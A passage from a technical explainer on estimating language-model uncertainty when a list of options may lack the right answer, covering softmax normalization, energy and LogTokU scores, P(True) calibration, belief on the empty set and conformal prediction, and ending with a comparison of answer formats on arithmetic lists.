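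In the Australian example, the model divides by a total of 100. This total is the softmax denominator, usually written Z. Its logarithm, ln Z, is a convenient measure of the common level of the logits, because adding a constant c to every logit adds c to ln Z. Here ln Z is ln 100, or about 4.61.

Language models learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token:

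loss = −ln p(correct) = ln Z − z(correct)

If every logit rises by ten, ln Z and the correct token's logit both rise by ten, so the loss stays the same. Training data therefore determine how far the logit for "A" should be above or below the logit for "Canberra", but not how high the logits should be overall.

The gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the logits, has the same property. It equals the token's probability p for each incorrect token and p − 1 for the correct one. With logits of 2, 1 and −1, and the first token correct, the gradients are −0.295, 0.259 and 0.035, which sum to zero apart from rounding. Moving the logits against the gradient from one example raises the correct one and lowers the rest by the same total, so their average does not change.

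The level still isn't random, because all of a model's logits come from the same weights. Learning from one text changes the logits for others, so the level could end up higher on familiar material. But any such pattern would be a side effect of training and may differ between models.

Some developers remove even the side effect. Google trained PaLM, a large language model it described in 2022, with an additional loss of 0.0001 × (ln Z)², which pushes ln Z towards zero and makes training more stable. Ai2 later used the same kind of penalty for its open model OLMo 2. When ln Z is 4.61, PaLM's penalty is only about 0.002. However, cross-entropy stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount, so even a small penalty can move ln Z.

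If the penalty worked perfectly, Z would be one for every input. Each logit would then equal the logarithm of its token's probability, so the logits would contain no information beyond the probabilities. In practice, ln Z may still vary a little on unusual inputs, and someone would have to measure whether that variation means anything. The penalty does not constrain the other lost quantity, the total probability of tokens outside the option list, which can still be 0.90 when Z is one.

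### Unfamiliar inputs and smaller activations

A defence of ordinary softmax confidence gives a reason to expect the level of the scores to fall on unfamiliar inputs. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) noted that softmax confidence does fairly well at detecting images unlike anything in the training data, although critics often say it can't detect such inputs. Published AUROC values ranged from 75% to 99%, and methods designed for the purpose typically added only 1% to 5%.

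Their explanation is that unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller last-layer activations, the numbers from which a network calculates its logits. Training makes the earlier layers respond to features that separate the classes, and an unfamiliar image has few of these features or has them in odd combinations. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so smaller activations bring all the logits closer to zero.

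Suppose a familiar image has logits of 4, 0 and −4, and an unfamiliar one has activations half as large, which give logits of 2, 0 and −2. ln Z falls from 4.02 to 2.14. The gaps between the logits also shrink, so confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.87, which still signals after normalization that the second image is unfamiliar. In this example the logits average zero for both images, and anyone who knew that could recover them from the probabilities.

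Pearce and colleagues trained networks on each of five image collections in turn, then tested them on a mix of images from that collection and the other four. The highest softmax probability separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 87.7%, while a score based on how common the activations were reached 92.6%. When they used five more specialised image collections and a network pretrained on a much larger one, the two figures were 99.0% and 100.0%.

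The difference between 87.7% and 92.6% roughly measures what softmax lost in the first experiment. The researchers attributed most of the remaining 7.4 points to images that produced the same activations as familiar ones. Reading the logits can't help with those images, because the distinction is lost before the network calculates the logits.

Most of these tests also have no right answer among the options. A network trained to name the digits 0 to 9 has ten options, and all ten are wrong for a picture of a shoe. Two of the collections both show digits, so the right label was available for that pair. The result suggests that low confidence can be a good warning when every option is wrong and the input is also strange. It is weaker evidence about the Australian list, where the question is familiar and only the answer is missing. The researchers limit their conclusions to unrelated sets of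 images and do not claim that the probabilities are calibrated.

### The energy score

Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020 that image classifiers should use the denominator itself to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their energy score is

E = −ln Z = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Low logits give a high energy. The two lists in the earlier example have identical option probabilities, but the logits 2, 1 and −1 have an energy of −2.35, while −8, −9 and −11 have an energy of 7.65. If a model had learned to give low logits to poor answers, an energy threshold would reject the second list and keep the first.

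For a language model, the evaluator has to decide which logits to add up. Over the whole vocabulary, the energy in the first Australian state is −ln 100, or −4.61. The exponentials of the three listed letters total 10, so over the list it is −ln 10, or −2.30. The two are related:

ln(total for the list) = ln Z + ln(answer mass)

Here that is 4.61 − 2.30 = 2.30, allowing for rounding. Energy over the list thus combines both lost quantities, so a high value could come from a low level, a small answer mass or both. To find the cause, an evaluator would have to record the two separately.

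The energy score has done badly as a test of whether language models' responses are correct. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with other measures on seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2 72B. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right responses from wrong ones.

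| Subject | Energy score | Highest softmax probability | Movement of internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53% | 65% | 75% |
| Reasoning | 48% | 55% | 64% |
| Knowledge | 48% | 54% | 64% |
| Understanding of texts | 51% | 58% | 65% |

The energy score performed close to chance, which is 50%. The highest softmax probability did better in all four subjects, even though normalization had removed the scores' overall level. The last column is the researchers' own method, which tracks how a model's internal representation of its response changes from layer to layer. They had an interest in showing that the older methods were weak, but no obvious reason to favour softmax probability over energy.

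The result fits the account of training above. If nothing in training ties the level to correctness, it can vary for reasons unrelated to the answer. A written response also contains many words, such as "the" and "therefore", whose scores have little to do with whether the conclusion is right. The energy at the single position where a model chooses a letter might be more useful, but this experiment doesn't show that.

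### Logits as amounts of evidence

A newer method, LogTokU, also uses the logits, but only the largest ones. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 2 for the name of an American president. The most probable name had a probability of only 0.377, because many names would be correct. A low next-token probability can mean that a model has learned several correct answers or that it has learned none. The researchers hoped that the size of the logits would distinguish the two cases.

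One approach treats each large logit as an amount of evidence. Suppose a model saw a question three times in training, once each with answers a, b and c. If it had instead seen the question 3,000 times, with each answer appearing 1,000 times, the proportions would be the same but there would be far more evidence for them. Statisticians express this difference with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of proportions. Its parameters α₁ to α_K act roughly like counts, and higher counts mean less doubt about the proportions.

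LogTokU sets each α equal to one of the K largest logits and computes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, or EU, is high when there is little evidence in total:

EU = K / ((α₁ + 1) + … + (α_K + 1))

Aleatoric uncertainty, or AU, is high when the evidence is spread evenly over the candidates. With α₀ as the sum of the α's and ψ as the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm, it is

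AU = −Σ (α_k / α₀) × (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1))

The table compares three pairs of logits that have the same softmax probabilities. Ma and colleagues use the first two pairs to show that softmax removes the logits' overall level. The third pair is what a perfect penalty on ln Z would produce.

| Logits | Softmax probabilities | EU | AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 18 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.050 | 0.679 |
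| 30 and 28 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.033 | 0.684 |
| −0.13 and −2.13 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 1.000 | undefined |

EU falls by a third between the first two rows, although the model would produce the same text in both cases. In the third row both logits are negative, so they count as no evidence if negative values are set to zero. A model whose logits were always negative would then have the highest possible EU on every question, however accurate it was.

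EU equals 1/(m + 1), where m is the average of the K largest logits, so ranking tokens by EU is the same as ranking them by m. AU depends on each logit's share of their sum. In the first row, the shares are 0.53 and 0.47, and AU is 0.679, close to the limit of 0.693 for two evenly matched candidates. LogTokU therefore rates the choice as nearly even, although the model would choose the first token 88% of the time.

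Cross-entropy doesn't change when all the logits shift by the same amount. Ma and colleagues accept this but argue that training still limits the logits. They rewrite the loss as a standard evidence-based loss plus some extra terms, which they interpret as a penalty on large logits. The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because changes in the two parts cancel when all the logits shift together. If the first token is correct, moving from logits of 20 and 18 to 30 and 28 raises the evidence-based loss from 0.644 to 0.660 and lowers the extra terms from −0.517 to −0.533, so the total stays at 0.127. If large logits do reflect experience, something other than this penalty must be the reason, perhaps the size of the activations.

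### Results for LogTokU and its successor

The case for LogTokU therefore rests on experiments. In the first, a model labelled the emotion in a short social media post and then decided whether to add a second label. It gained a point if the second label was also correct and could lose what it had earned if that label was wrong. Adding the second label only when EU was low gave the best score for all six Llama models, beating the next best method by 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points.

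The comparison is flawed because at least one of the alternatives to LogTokU was probably weaker than it needed to be. The probability rule added a second label when the highest probability was high, and the entropy rule added one when entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, was high. A high top probability usually means low entropy, so the two rules mostly added second labels in opposite cases.

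The second experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models wrote their own answers, which were graded automatically by their similarity to reference answers. The reliability score, 1 / (AU × EU), separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 70% to 80%, depending on the model, compared with 64% to 73% for entropy and 61% to 68% for the probability of the chosen tokens. Because the score multiplies the two uncertainties, these results don't show how much the level of the logits contributed.

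Even where EU alone works, it may be measuring how far the leading tokens' logits are above the rest of the vocabulary's, rather than the common level. The average of the largest logits rises with either. Softmax preserves the gaps between logits, so anyone with the complete list of next-token probabilities could measure them. A researcher could test this explanation by subtracting the average logit from every logit before calculating EU and checking whether its advantage remains.

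LogTokU needs access to the logits, which companies rarely provide. In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by using a small open model as a stand-in. They collect responses from the commercial model and train the small one to imitate them until a third network can no longer distinguish the two models' responses. To estimate the uncertainty of a new response, they run it through the small model and apply the LogTokU formulas to its logits. They report an average AUROC improvement of 18.2% over the strongest earlier methods that work without access to the model's internals, and say that a stand-in 1% of the commercial model's size is enough.

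The small imitation model can't learn the commercial model's logit level from any amount of its text, because that level has no effect on what the commercial model writes. Cui and colleagues measure how the small model scores a response after seeing many others like it. This may be a good way to find errors, but it is evidence about the small model's logits rather than the commercial model's.

### A familiar question with the answer missing

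In their main experiments, LogTokU, its successor and the comparison that included the energy score tested whether a model's response was right. None of these experiments removed the right answer from a list to see whether the score changed. The emotion-labeling task comes closest to such a test because the model chose from a list, but it always gave at least one label, so it could never reject them all.

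Finding false responses, often called hallucination detection, is a different task from detecting that every option is wrong. Scores such as EU are meant to show whether a model has much experience with a question. Training data usually mentions the capital of Australia many times, so a model's logits might be high and its EU low whether or not Canberra is on the list. For an obscure district in another country, the logits might be low even though the right town is listed. If the level of the logits follows familiarity, a test based on that level would wrongly accept a list without Canberra and wrongly reject the list with the right town.

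The level of the scores could still change when the right answer is missing. If a model detects the mismatch while processing the list, its activations at the answer position might differ from those for ordinary exam questions. Someone could test this by recording ln Z and the answer mass for the same questions with and without their right answers. Munot's method of removing every correct option would supply the lists, but the test would need an open model because the three commercial models in that study return only normalized probabilities.

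### Belief on the empty set

The transferable belief model, which Philippe Smets developed from the late 1980s, gives one precise account of what an unnormalized score could mean if an evaluator reported it to a caller. The model spreads a total belief of one over sets of answers instead of single answers. Belief assigned to the set {Sydney, Melbourne} means that the answer is one of the two, without favoring either.

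Smets also allowed belief on the empty set, which contains no answers. An earlier version of the theory, by Glenn Shafer, had required this to be zero. Smets argued that it needn't be if the list might be incomplete. In the first Australian state, a report in this form would be:

| Set of answers | Belief |
|---|---|
| {Sydney} | 0.06 |
| {Melbourne} | 0.03 |
| {Perth} | 0.01 |
| Empty set | 0.90 |

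If the caller has to bet on one of the cities, Smets's rule first splits any belief in a set of several answers equally among them, then divides each answer's belief by one minus the belief on the empty set. Here this gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as the option probabilities. But Smets normalizes only when someone has to bet, and keeps the original beliefs for every other purpose.

The same scheme separates two cases that look identical after softmax. Someone who is sure the capital is one of the three cities, but has no idea which, puts a belief of one on {Sydney, Melbourne, Perth}. Someone who thinks all three are almost certainly wrong puts 0.97 on the empty set and 0.01 on each city. In both cases, the betting probability for each city is one third.

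An example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows what can go wrong when the empty set has to stay at zero. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of meningitis and a 0.01 chance of a brain tumour. A second gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The usual way of combining independent evidence multiplies their beliefs. A tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors allow, and it gets 0.0001. The other 0.9999 belongs to pairs of diagnoses that contradict each other, so it goes to the empty set. Shafer's version discards that 0.9999 and rescales the rest, which makes a tumour certain although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Smets's version leaves the 0.9999 on the empty set.

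Zadeh's example also shows that belief can land on the empty set either because the right diagnosis is missing from the list or because one of the doctors is mistaken. A caller who sees 0.9999 there knows that something is wrong but can't tell which of the two it is.

The probability outside a list can serve as belief on the empty set only if it meets two conditions. First, if the caller adds Canberra, the 0.85 that belongs to it should move from the empty set to {Canberra}. Second, nothing should change if the model starts putting its answers in bold type. The total probability outside the list fails the second condition, as Mistral's diagnoses show. Counting only the tokens that express a rejection or an unlisted answer comes closer, but only for models that output their rejections.

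The overall level of the logits can't be read directly as a degree of belief, because it has no fixed zero and isn't a share of any total. A developer could collect lists of options with and without a right answer, record ln Z (the log of the softmax denominator) for each, and fit a curve that converts ln Z into the probability that the right answer is missing. If ln Z were unrelated to whether the answer is missing, the curve would be flat and give every list the same probability.

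## Is it better to ask of each answer whether it is true?

Fitting a curve to ln Z requires logits, which most callers never see, but any caller can ask about each answer separately. For example, a program can ask whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, then ask the same about Melbourne and Perth, instead of asking which of the three is the capital. Each answer then has its own probability of being true, and the probabilities of n answers can add up to anything from 0 to n. They can all be low if every answer is wrong, and several can be high if several answers are right.

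### A separate pair for every answer

A per-answer judgement usually still ends in a softmax, but over the exhaustive pair "true" and "false". Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the exponential of the "true" logit gives

P(true) = exp(z_true) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_true − z_false)))

The probability of "true" is the sigmoid of the difference between the "true" and "false" logits. A network that produces a single logit per answer and applies a sigmoid to it is equivalent, with the "false" logit fixed at zero. In both cases, each answer in effect has its own outside option, "false".

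The gap between the "true" and "false" logits provides a fixed reference level, which a comparison among cities lacks. In the two Australian states described earlier, a perfect judge would give Sydney a probability of 0.06 in the first and 0.54 in the second, so the gaps would be −2.75 and +0.16. A Choice over the three cities gave Sydney 0.6 in both states.

### P(True), from 2022 onwards

Kadavath and colleagues gave this kind of judgement its usual name, P(True). They noted that a model can do well on a multiple-choice question by comparing the options, and they wanted to know whether it could also judge each option independently. Their prompt stated a question and a proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A) True".

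They took existing multiple-choice questions and kept the correct answer and one random wrong answer from each. Their largest model was well calibrated when judging whether each answer was true, except that it was overconfident at probabilities near 0 and 1. Models from the same family had done badly with "none of the above".

The researchers then had the models judge their own answers to trivia questions, sums, word problems and programming tasks, which was harder. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed near 0.5. Twenty examples greatly improved the calibration, but did less to help the models separate right answers from wrong ones. Still, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than the average answer, and the gap grew with model size. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models.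 Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

Later work has made the method look less dependable. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself* (2026) reviews studies in which the reliability of a model's stated confidence depended strongly on the prompt and on how researchers extracted the number. It also sets a stricter test for P(True), requiring it to outperform the likelihood the model assigned to its answer when generating it, a measure that requires no extra question.

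The original calibration result may also not carry over to lists, because half of the statements in that test were true. Suppose a model calibrated under those conditions gives an answer a probability of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. On a list of twenty answers with one correct, the starting odds for each answer are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence supports odds of only 4 to 19, or a probability of 0.17. If the model doesn't adjust for this, its probabilities of "true" will be far too high.

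### A lean towards "yes"

Decision models make this error on long lists of labels. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets and compared it with two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. For three of the datasets, they asked a separate yes/no question about each label. The labels were 28 emotions that a social media comment might express, eight kinds of harmful content and eight kinds of unfair contract clause.

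Only 4.1% of these labels applied, but Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.209. Its calibration error pooled over the three datasets was 0.168, with about 85% of the answers coming from the emotion questions. Gemma's error was 0.161 and Qwen's was 0.119, and both models also gave "yes" too high a probability. For Jev's Choice answers, the median calibration error per dataset was 0.028.

The comparison with Choice answers isn't entirely fair, because normalization rules out one kind of error. The probabilities of n options sum to 1, so their average is always 1/n. If exactly one option is correct, 1/n is also the share of options that are correct, so a Choice gets this average right however poor its individual probabilities are. Separate judgements can get the average wrong because their probabilities don't have to sum to 1.

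Deußer and colleagues attribute the excess to asking about each emotion separately, so that Jev doesn't take into account that usually only one or two of the 28 apply. Results for other kinds of statement fit this explanation better than a fixed preference for "yes". The table combines figures from Deußer and colleagues with some from Li and colleagues, whose items each had three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct.

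| Statements that Jev judged | Share that were true | Average probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| One label from a long set applies | 0.041 | 0.209 |
| One named label out of three applies | 0.333 | 0.380 |
| Single yes/no questions from eight datasets | 0.518 | 0.465 |
| Either of two named labels out of three applies | 0.667 | 0.624 |
| One named label out of three does not apply | 0.667 | 0.674 |

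Jev's probabilities are too high for statements that are rarely true and mostly a little too low for statements that are true at least half the time. Qwen's probabilities also switch from too high to too low, but at a lower point. They are too high for rare labels and too low for single labels out of three, which received an average of 0.238.

Another clue is that Jev's calibration error, 0.168, is exactly the difference between 0.209 and 0.041. The two can be equal only if Jev's probabilities were too high or exactly right in every bin. A wrong assumption about how often labels apply would have this effect, because it multiplies all the odds by the same factor.

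Isolation can't be the whole explanation, though. Li and colleagues told Jev in every question that exactly one of three labels applied, and it still gave individual labels too much probability. Some models may also tend to agree. The chat models that Wang's group tested seemed to do this when they accepted many wrong answers as true.

A caller can correct much of the excess by raising the threshold. Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 examples to choose a threshold for each label, then applied it to new examples. They measured the results by F1, which is high only if most of the flagged labels are correct and most of the correct labels are flagged. Jev's F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.75 on unfair clauses and from 0.24 to 0.35 on emotions. Half of the emotions needed a threshold of about 0.86 or higher. On a set of 116 prompts that might contain hidden instructions, Jev instead flagged too few. At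 a threshold of 0.5 it raised no false alarms but missed half of the attacks, although it ranked attacks above harmless prompts almost perfectly.

Choosing a better threshold helps only if the model ranks statements well. Jev's AUROC was 0.994 on unfair clauses, so a good threshold existed. On German contract clauses that might be void under German law, the AUROC was 0.784, and choosing a threshold brought no improvement.

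Tang and Zheng describe a similar excess in a study of police crash reports. Jev's probabilities implied that a typical event occurred in 4.8% of cases, while human coders found it in 2.7%. Recalibrating on separate data cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. All these corrections assume that labels will stay as common as they were in the data used to fit the corrections. To correct probabilities for lists of answers, the caller would need example lists both with and without a correct answer, in realistic proportions.

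### What an isolated question leaves out

Sometimes a wrong answer is recognisable only beside a better one. In the exam question about an unborn vertebrate, for example, "an embryo" looks right until "a fetus" appears beside it. Other questions are worded as comparisons, and a model has to see all five replies to judge whether one is the best of five.

A caller can show the whole list and still ask about one answer at a time. Kadavath and colleagues tried something similar. For example, they asked for the third president of the United States, listed five answers that the model had written earlier, such as James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson and John Adams, and then asked whether a particular one was true. Seeing the other answers improved the model's judgements on all of the short-answer tasks, but helped less with long answers such as programs.

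This format still gives each answer a separate probability, so all of them can be low. But it might encourage the model to approve whichever answer looks least wrong. On questions the model couldn't answer, all five ideas would often have been incorrect, so the experiment must have included lists without a correct answer. The published results don't report those lists separately.

With Jev, asking more questions adds few input tokens, because they can share one request. A request with 28 questions about emotions used 765 input tokens on average, compared with 559 for a text-classification request with one question. Li and colleagues also found that sending ten related questions together instead of separately changed the answers by 0.0116 on average, about as much as repeating an identical request did. Questions in the same request therefore don't seem to affect each other. An ordinary language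 model needs a separate judgement for each answer, although software can process the shared text once and reuse it.

### Answers that contradict each other

If a caller asks related questions separately, nothing forces the probabilities to be consistent. Li and colleagues measured this inconsistency by asking, for each of the three labels on 160 items, whether the label applied and whether it didn't. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to one.

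They tested Jev and two ways of getting a probability from Qwen3.8-27B. In one, they read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. In the other, the model wrote its probabilities out as numbers.

| Result for 480 pairs | Jev | Qwen, next token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from one | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
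| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev was the most consistent, but random variation explained only part of its error. Its answers varied slightly between repeated requests, and a perfectly consistent model with that much variation would have missed by only 0.013. Qwen's next-token probabilities were often contradictory. When the label was "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from another, Qwen gave an average probability of 0.11 to the statement that the label applied and 0.42 to the statement that it didn't.

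The result for Qwen also shows that P(True) depends on how an evaluator obtains it. The model was biased towards "no" when the researchers read P(True) from the next token and towards "yes" when the model wrote it as a number. An evaluator who used only one method might mistake that method's bias for the model's assessment of the answer.

Jev's errors add up when there are more than two possibilities. The probabilities of the three labels summed to more than one on 159 of the 160 items, and the average sum was 1.14. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.24, and a program uses them as fair prices for three tickets, each of which pays $1 if its label is correct. Buying all three would cost the program $1.14, and it would always get back $1. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used guaranteed losses of this kind to argue that degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability.

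If a list may lack the right answer and at most one answer can be correct, the probabilities contradict each other only when they total more than one. A good judge would return a total of 0.10 in the first Australian state. For long lists, however, the total is a poor guide, and the individual probabilities are more useful. Researchers have never observed a probability below 0.01 from Jev, so twenty answers would total at least 0.20, and 255 answers, the most that a Choice allows, would total at least 2.55 even if Jev rejected every one as firmly as it can.

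The pairs give some reason for confidence in firm rejections. When Jev's probability for a label was between 0.3 and 0.7, the two opposites missed a total of one by 0.142 on average. When the probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, they missed by only 0.018. To reject a whole list, a model needs low probabilities for all the answers, which is where Jev was most consistent. (A consistent model can still be wrong. A model that gave every label one third and every negation two thirds would pass all of these tests without telling the caller anything.)

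A caller could also ask both questions and average the results, counting a low probability for "not Sydney" as support for Sydney. Based on the averages Li and colleagues report, this would reduce Jev's excess for single labels from 0.047 to about 0.020. Most of the benefit would come from their sentence pairs, where the excess would fall from 0.045 to 0.008. On their medical items it would fall only from 0.050 to about 0.040, because Jev also gave the negations too little probability there.

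### Why rescaling brings the old problem back

If the separate probabilities total 1.14, dividing each by that total would again hide whether every answer is wrong. The two Australian states would both end up with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Rescaling the sigmoids to sum to 1 gives almost exactly the original softmax when all the answers are poor, which is when the caller most needs to reject the list. For a very negative logit, the 1 in the sigmoid's divisor is negligible, so the sigmoid nearly equals exp(z). The earlier logits of −8, −9 and −11 have sigmoids of 0.000335, 0.000123 and 0.000017. Dividing these by their total gives 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, which match the softmax probabilities to within 0.001. For logits of 2, 1 and −1, rescaling gives 0.47, 0.39 and 0.14, which differ noticeably from the softmax probabilities.

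Rescaling is sometimes appropriate. Tang and Zheng report that asking Jev one yes/no question per option and rescaling the answers gave much better calibration than asking for a Choice in one study of simulated populations. If each simulated person has to pick one of the options, the list is exhaustive, so the total of the yes/no probabilities carries no information about a missing answer. But the benefit may not extend to other tasks. On the three-label items, Jev's yes/no and Choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.091 on average, and by 0.096 after rescaling. Li and colleagues conclude that callers shouldn't treat separate yes/no answers as a distribution or combine different question types in one rule.

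There is a way to enforce "at most one" without also enforcing "at least one". Suppose the judgements are independent, and then rule out every case in which two or more answers are true. If oᵢ is the odds of answer i, or pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), the remaining cases have the probabilities

P(only answer i is true) = oᵢ / (1 + o₁ + … + oₙ)

P(no answer is true) = 1 / (1 + o₁ + … + oₙ)

Dividing each answer's odds by one plus the sum of all the odds is a softmax with a null option whose logit is zero, because the odds equal exp(z) for a sigmoid with logit z. For separate probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, this gives 0.91 to "no answer is true" and 0.06 to Sydney. But small errors accumulate, as they do for any fixed null option. If every answer is wrong and each gets 0.05, the calculated chance that none is true is 0.86 for three answers and only 0.49 for twenty. The judgements are also unlikely to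 be independent, since a model that wrongly gives Sydney a high probability may do the same with Melbourne for the same reason.

### A separate estimate for the list

Another approach is for the caller to keep the comparison between options, but also estimate the probability that the list contains the right answer and multiply each option's probability by that estimate. If the estimate for the Australian list is 0.05, the options' probabilities then add up to 0.05, and the remaining 0.95 is the estimated probability that every option is wrong.

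| Answer | Option probability | Probability after multiplying by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Melbourne | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Perth | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Not on the list | – | 0.95 |

The probabilities of the three cities now total 0.05, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 rejects them all. No answer can have a higher probability than the estimate that the list contains the correct one, so the program can accept an answer only if that estimate is above the threshold. The odds among the cities stay the same, which preserves the comparison that is lost when each city is asked about separately. The method assumes that at most one answer is correct.

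The weak point of this method is its estimate of whether the list contains the right answer. The simplest way to get that estimate is to ask whether the capital is Sydney, Melbourne or Perth. Li and colleagues tested short questions of this kind, each asking whether either of two labels applied. One of the two was right in two thirds of the questions, but Jev gave "yes" an average probability of only 0.624, and Qwen's next-token readout gave it 0.435. Jev's probability for "either X or Y" was also, on average, 0.137 lower than the sum of its separate probabilities for X and Y. Using Jev for this estimate might therefore reject too many good lists, at least when good lists are common. Qwen's readouts are even less reliable because nearly 30% of them had an answer mass below 0.8.

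The multiplication also combines a yes/no question with a Choice, which Li and colleagues advise against. The products can't contradict each other because they always sum to the estimate for the list. But a threshold chosen for either question alone may not suit the products, so the caller would have to test them separately.

A developer could instead train a model to make the estimate, as Jeva does. Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar extra output, called P(IK) for "I know". Before anyone proposes an answer, it predicts whether the model will answer the question correctly. For each training question they sampled 30 answers, and if 20 were correct, the model learned to predict about two thirds. On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864.

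P(IK) can't estimate whether a list includes the correct answer. A model that is certain about Canberra should have a high P(IK) for Australia's capital even when the list omits Canberra. But the experiment shows how such an estimate might transfer to new tasks. When the model was trained on trivia alone, the AUROC fell to 0.606 on a task that required it to supply the last word of a passage, and the probabilities were uniformly too low. Including that task in the training raised the AUROC to 0.853. An estimate of whether a list includes the correct answer might likewise need training examples from the kind of list it will be used on.

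Callers may already have records that give a rough estimate of how often the right option is missing. If a company's search fails to find the right invoice in 10% of cases, multiplying every option probability by 0.9 corrects the average. But this can't identify which lists lack the right invoice, because it applies the same factor to every list.

### Sets of answers that can be empty

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of answers instead of a probability for each. It uses examples with known answers to decide which answers to keep, and it guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

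*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains a common version of conformal prediction that starts from softmax probabilities. The user collects the probabilities that a model gave to the right labels and finds a cutoff that about 95% of them reach. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose probability is at least the cutoff.

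This version has the same limit. The largest of n probabilities is always at least 1/n, so the set can't be empty if the cutoff is 1/n or lower. A higher cutoff may not help either. With a cutoff of 0.4, the set for the Australian list contains only Sydney, which a caller could easily mistake for a confident answer.

*Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) tests each label alone. Instead of estimating how probable a label is for an input, the method estimates p(x | y), or how typical the input x is of the label y. Each label has its own cutoff, and the set contains the labels that pass:

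C(x) = all labels y for which the estimate of p(x | y) is above the cutoff for y

Suppose a user scores 199 photographs of cats by how typical they are and sets the cutoff at the tenth-lowest score. A new cat photograph from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the lowest ten and falling below the cutoff. The user repeats this for dogs. The cat and dog scores don't have to sum to a fixed total, so a photograph of a cactus may fall below both cutoffs. Both labels are then rejected, and the set of accepted labels is empty.

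An empty set means that every option is rejected, which option probabilities can't express, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists it among "apparently nonsensical" outputs. That judgement makes sense if the user has assumed that one of the labels must be right.

The guarantee is that the set contains the right label at least 95% of the time, averaged over the examples used to set the cutoffs and over new inputs. The method can still do much worse on a particular group of inputs. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples and that every input has a right label among the options.

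Under these conditions, the set can be empty for at most 5% of ordinary inputs, because an empty set never contains the right label. This limits how often a caller wrongly rejects a list that contains the answer, but not how often they accept one that doesn't. The guarantee doesn't apply to inputs with no right label, such as a cactus, and a fox might look enough like a dog to pass the test. How often the set is empty when every label is wrong depends on how well the scores distinguish such inputs from ordinary ones.

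A separate cutoff for each label requires a fixed set of labels, such as a bank's complaint categories, and enough examples of each. The options sent to a decision model can change with every request, so a caller could instead use a single cutoff based on the per-answer probabilities that the model gave to known correct answers. If 95% of correct answers got at least 0.3, the program would keep every answer at 0.3 or above and reject the list if none remained.

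A bias toward "yes" wouldn't break the guarantee for this version, since the cutoff depends only on how correct answers rank among themselves. But it would put more wrong answers above the cutoff, and even one would keep the set from being empty.

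## Which repair works best when they are tried on the same questions?

A caller whose list may lack the right answer can add a "none of the above" option or ask about each answer separately. Most tests of these two methods used different models and questions, so their results can't show which works better. In September 2026, Zhong and colleagues compared them by giving Jev the same candidates in several forms. They couldn't include unnormalized scores, because Jev doesn't return any.

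### One sum in three forms

The researchers wrote 100 problems of the form a + b − c and made two lists of three candidate answers for each. The first list had the correct answer, a number that was too low by 2 and a number that was too high by 3. The second list replaced the correct answer with a number that was too high by 1. For 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, the second list was 642, 639 and 644.

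Jev received every list in three forms. The menu was a single Choice among the three candidates and "None". The true/false form was a separate Choice between "true" and "false" for each candidate. The yes/no form changed only the question-type field in those requests, from Choice to Noul, Jev's type for yes/no questions. In the last two forms, a candidate was accepted if its probability of being correct was at least 0.5, and a list was scored as correct only if Jev judged all three candidates correctly.

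Given the options 642, 639 and 644, Jev accepted 639 in the menu and true/false forms but rejected all three in the yes/no form. The results for all 100 problems follow the same pattern.

| Form | Correct when the answer is listed | Correct when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Menu with "None" | 99% | 7% |
| True/false choice for each candidate | 61% | 27% |
| Yes/no question for each candidate | 97% | 99% |

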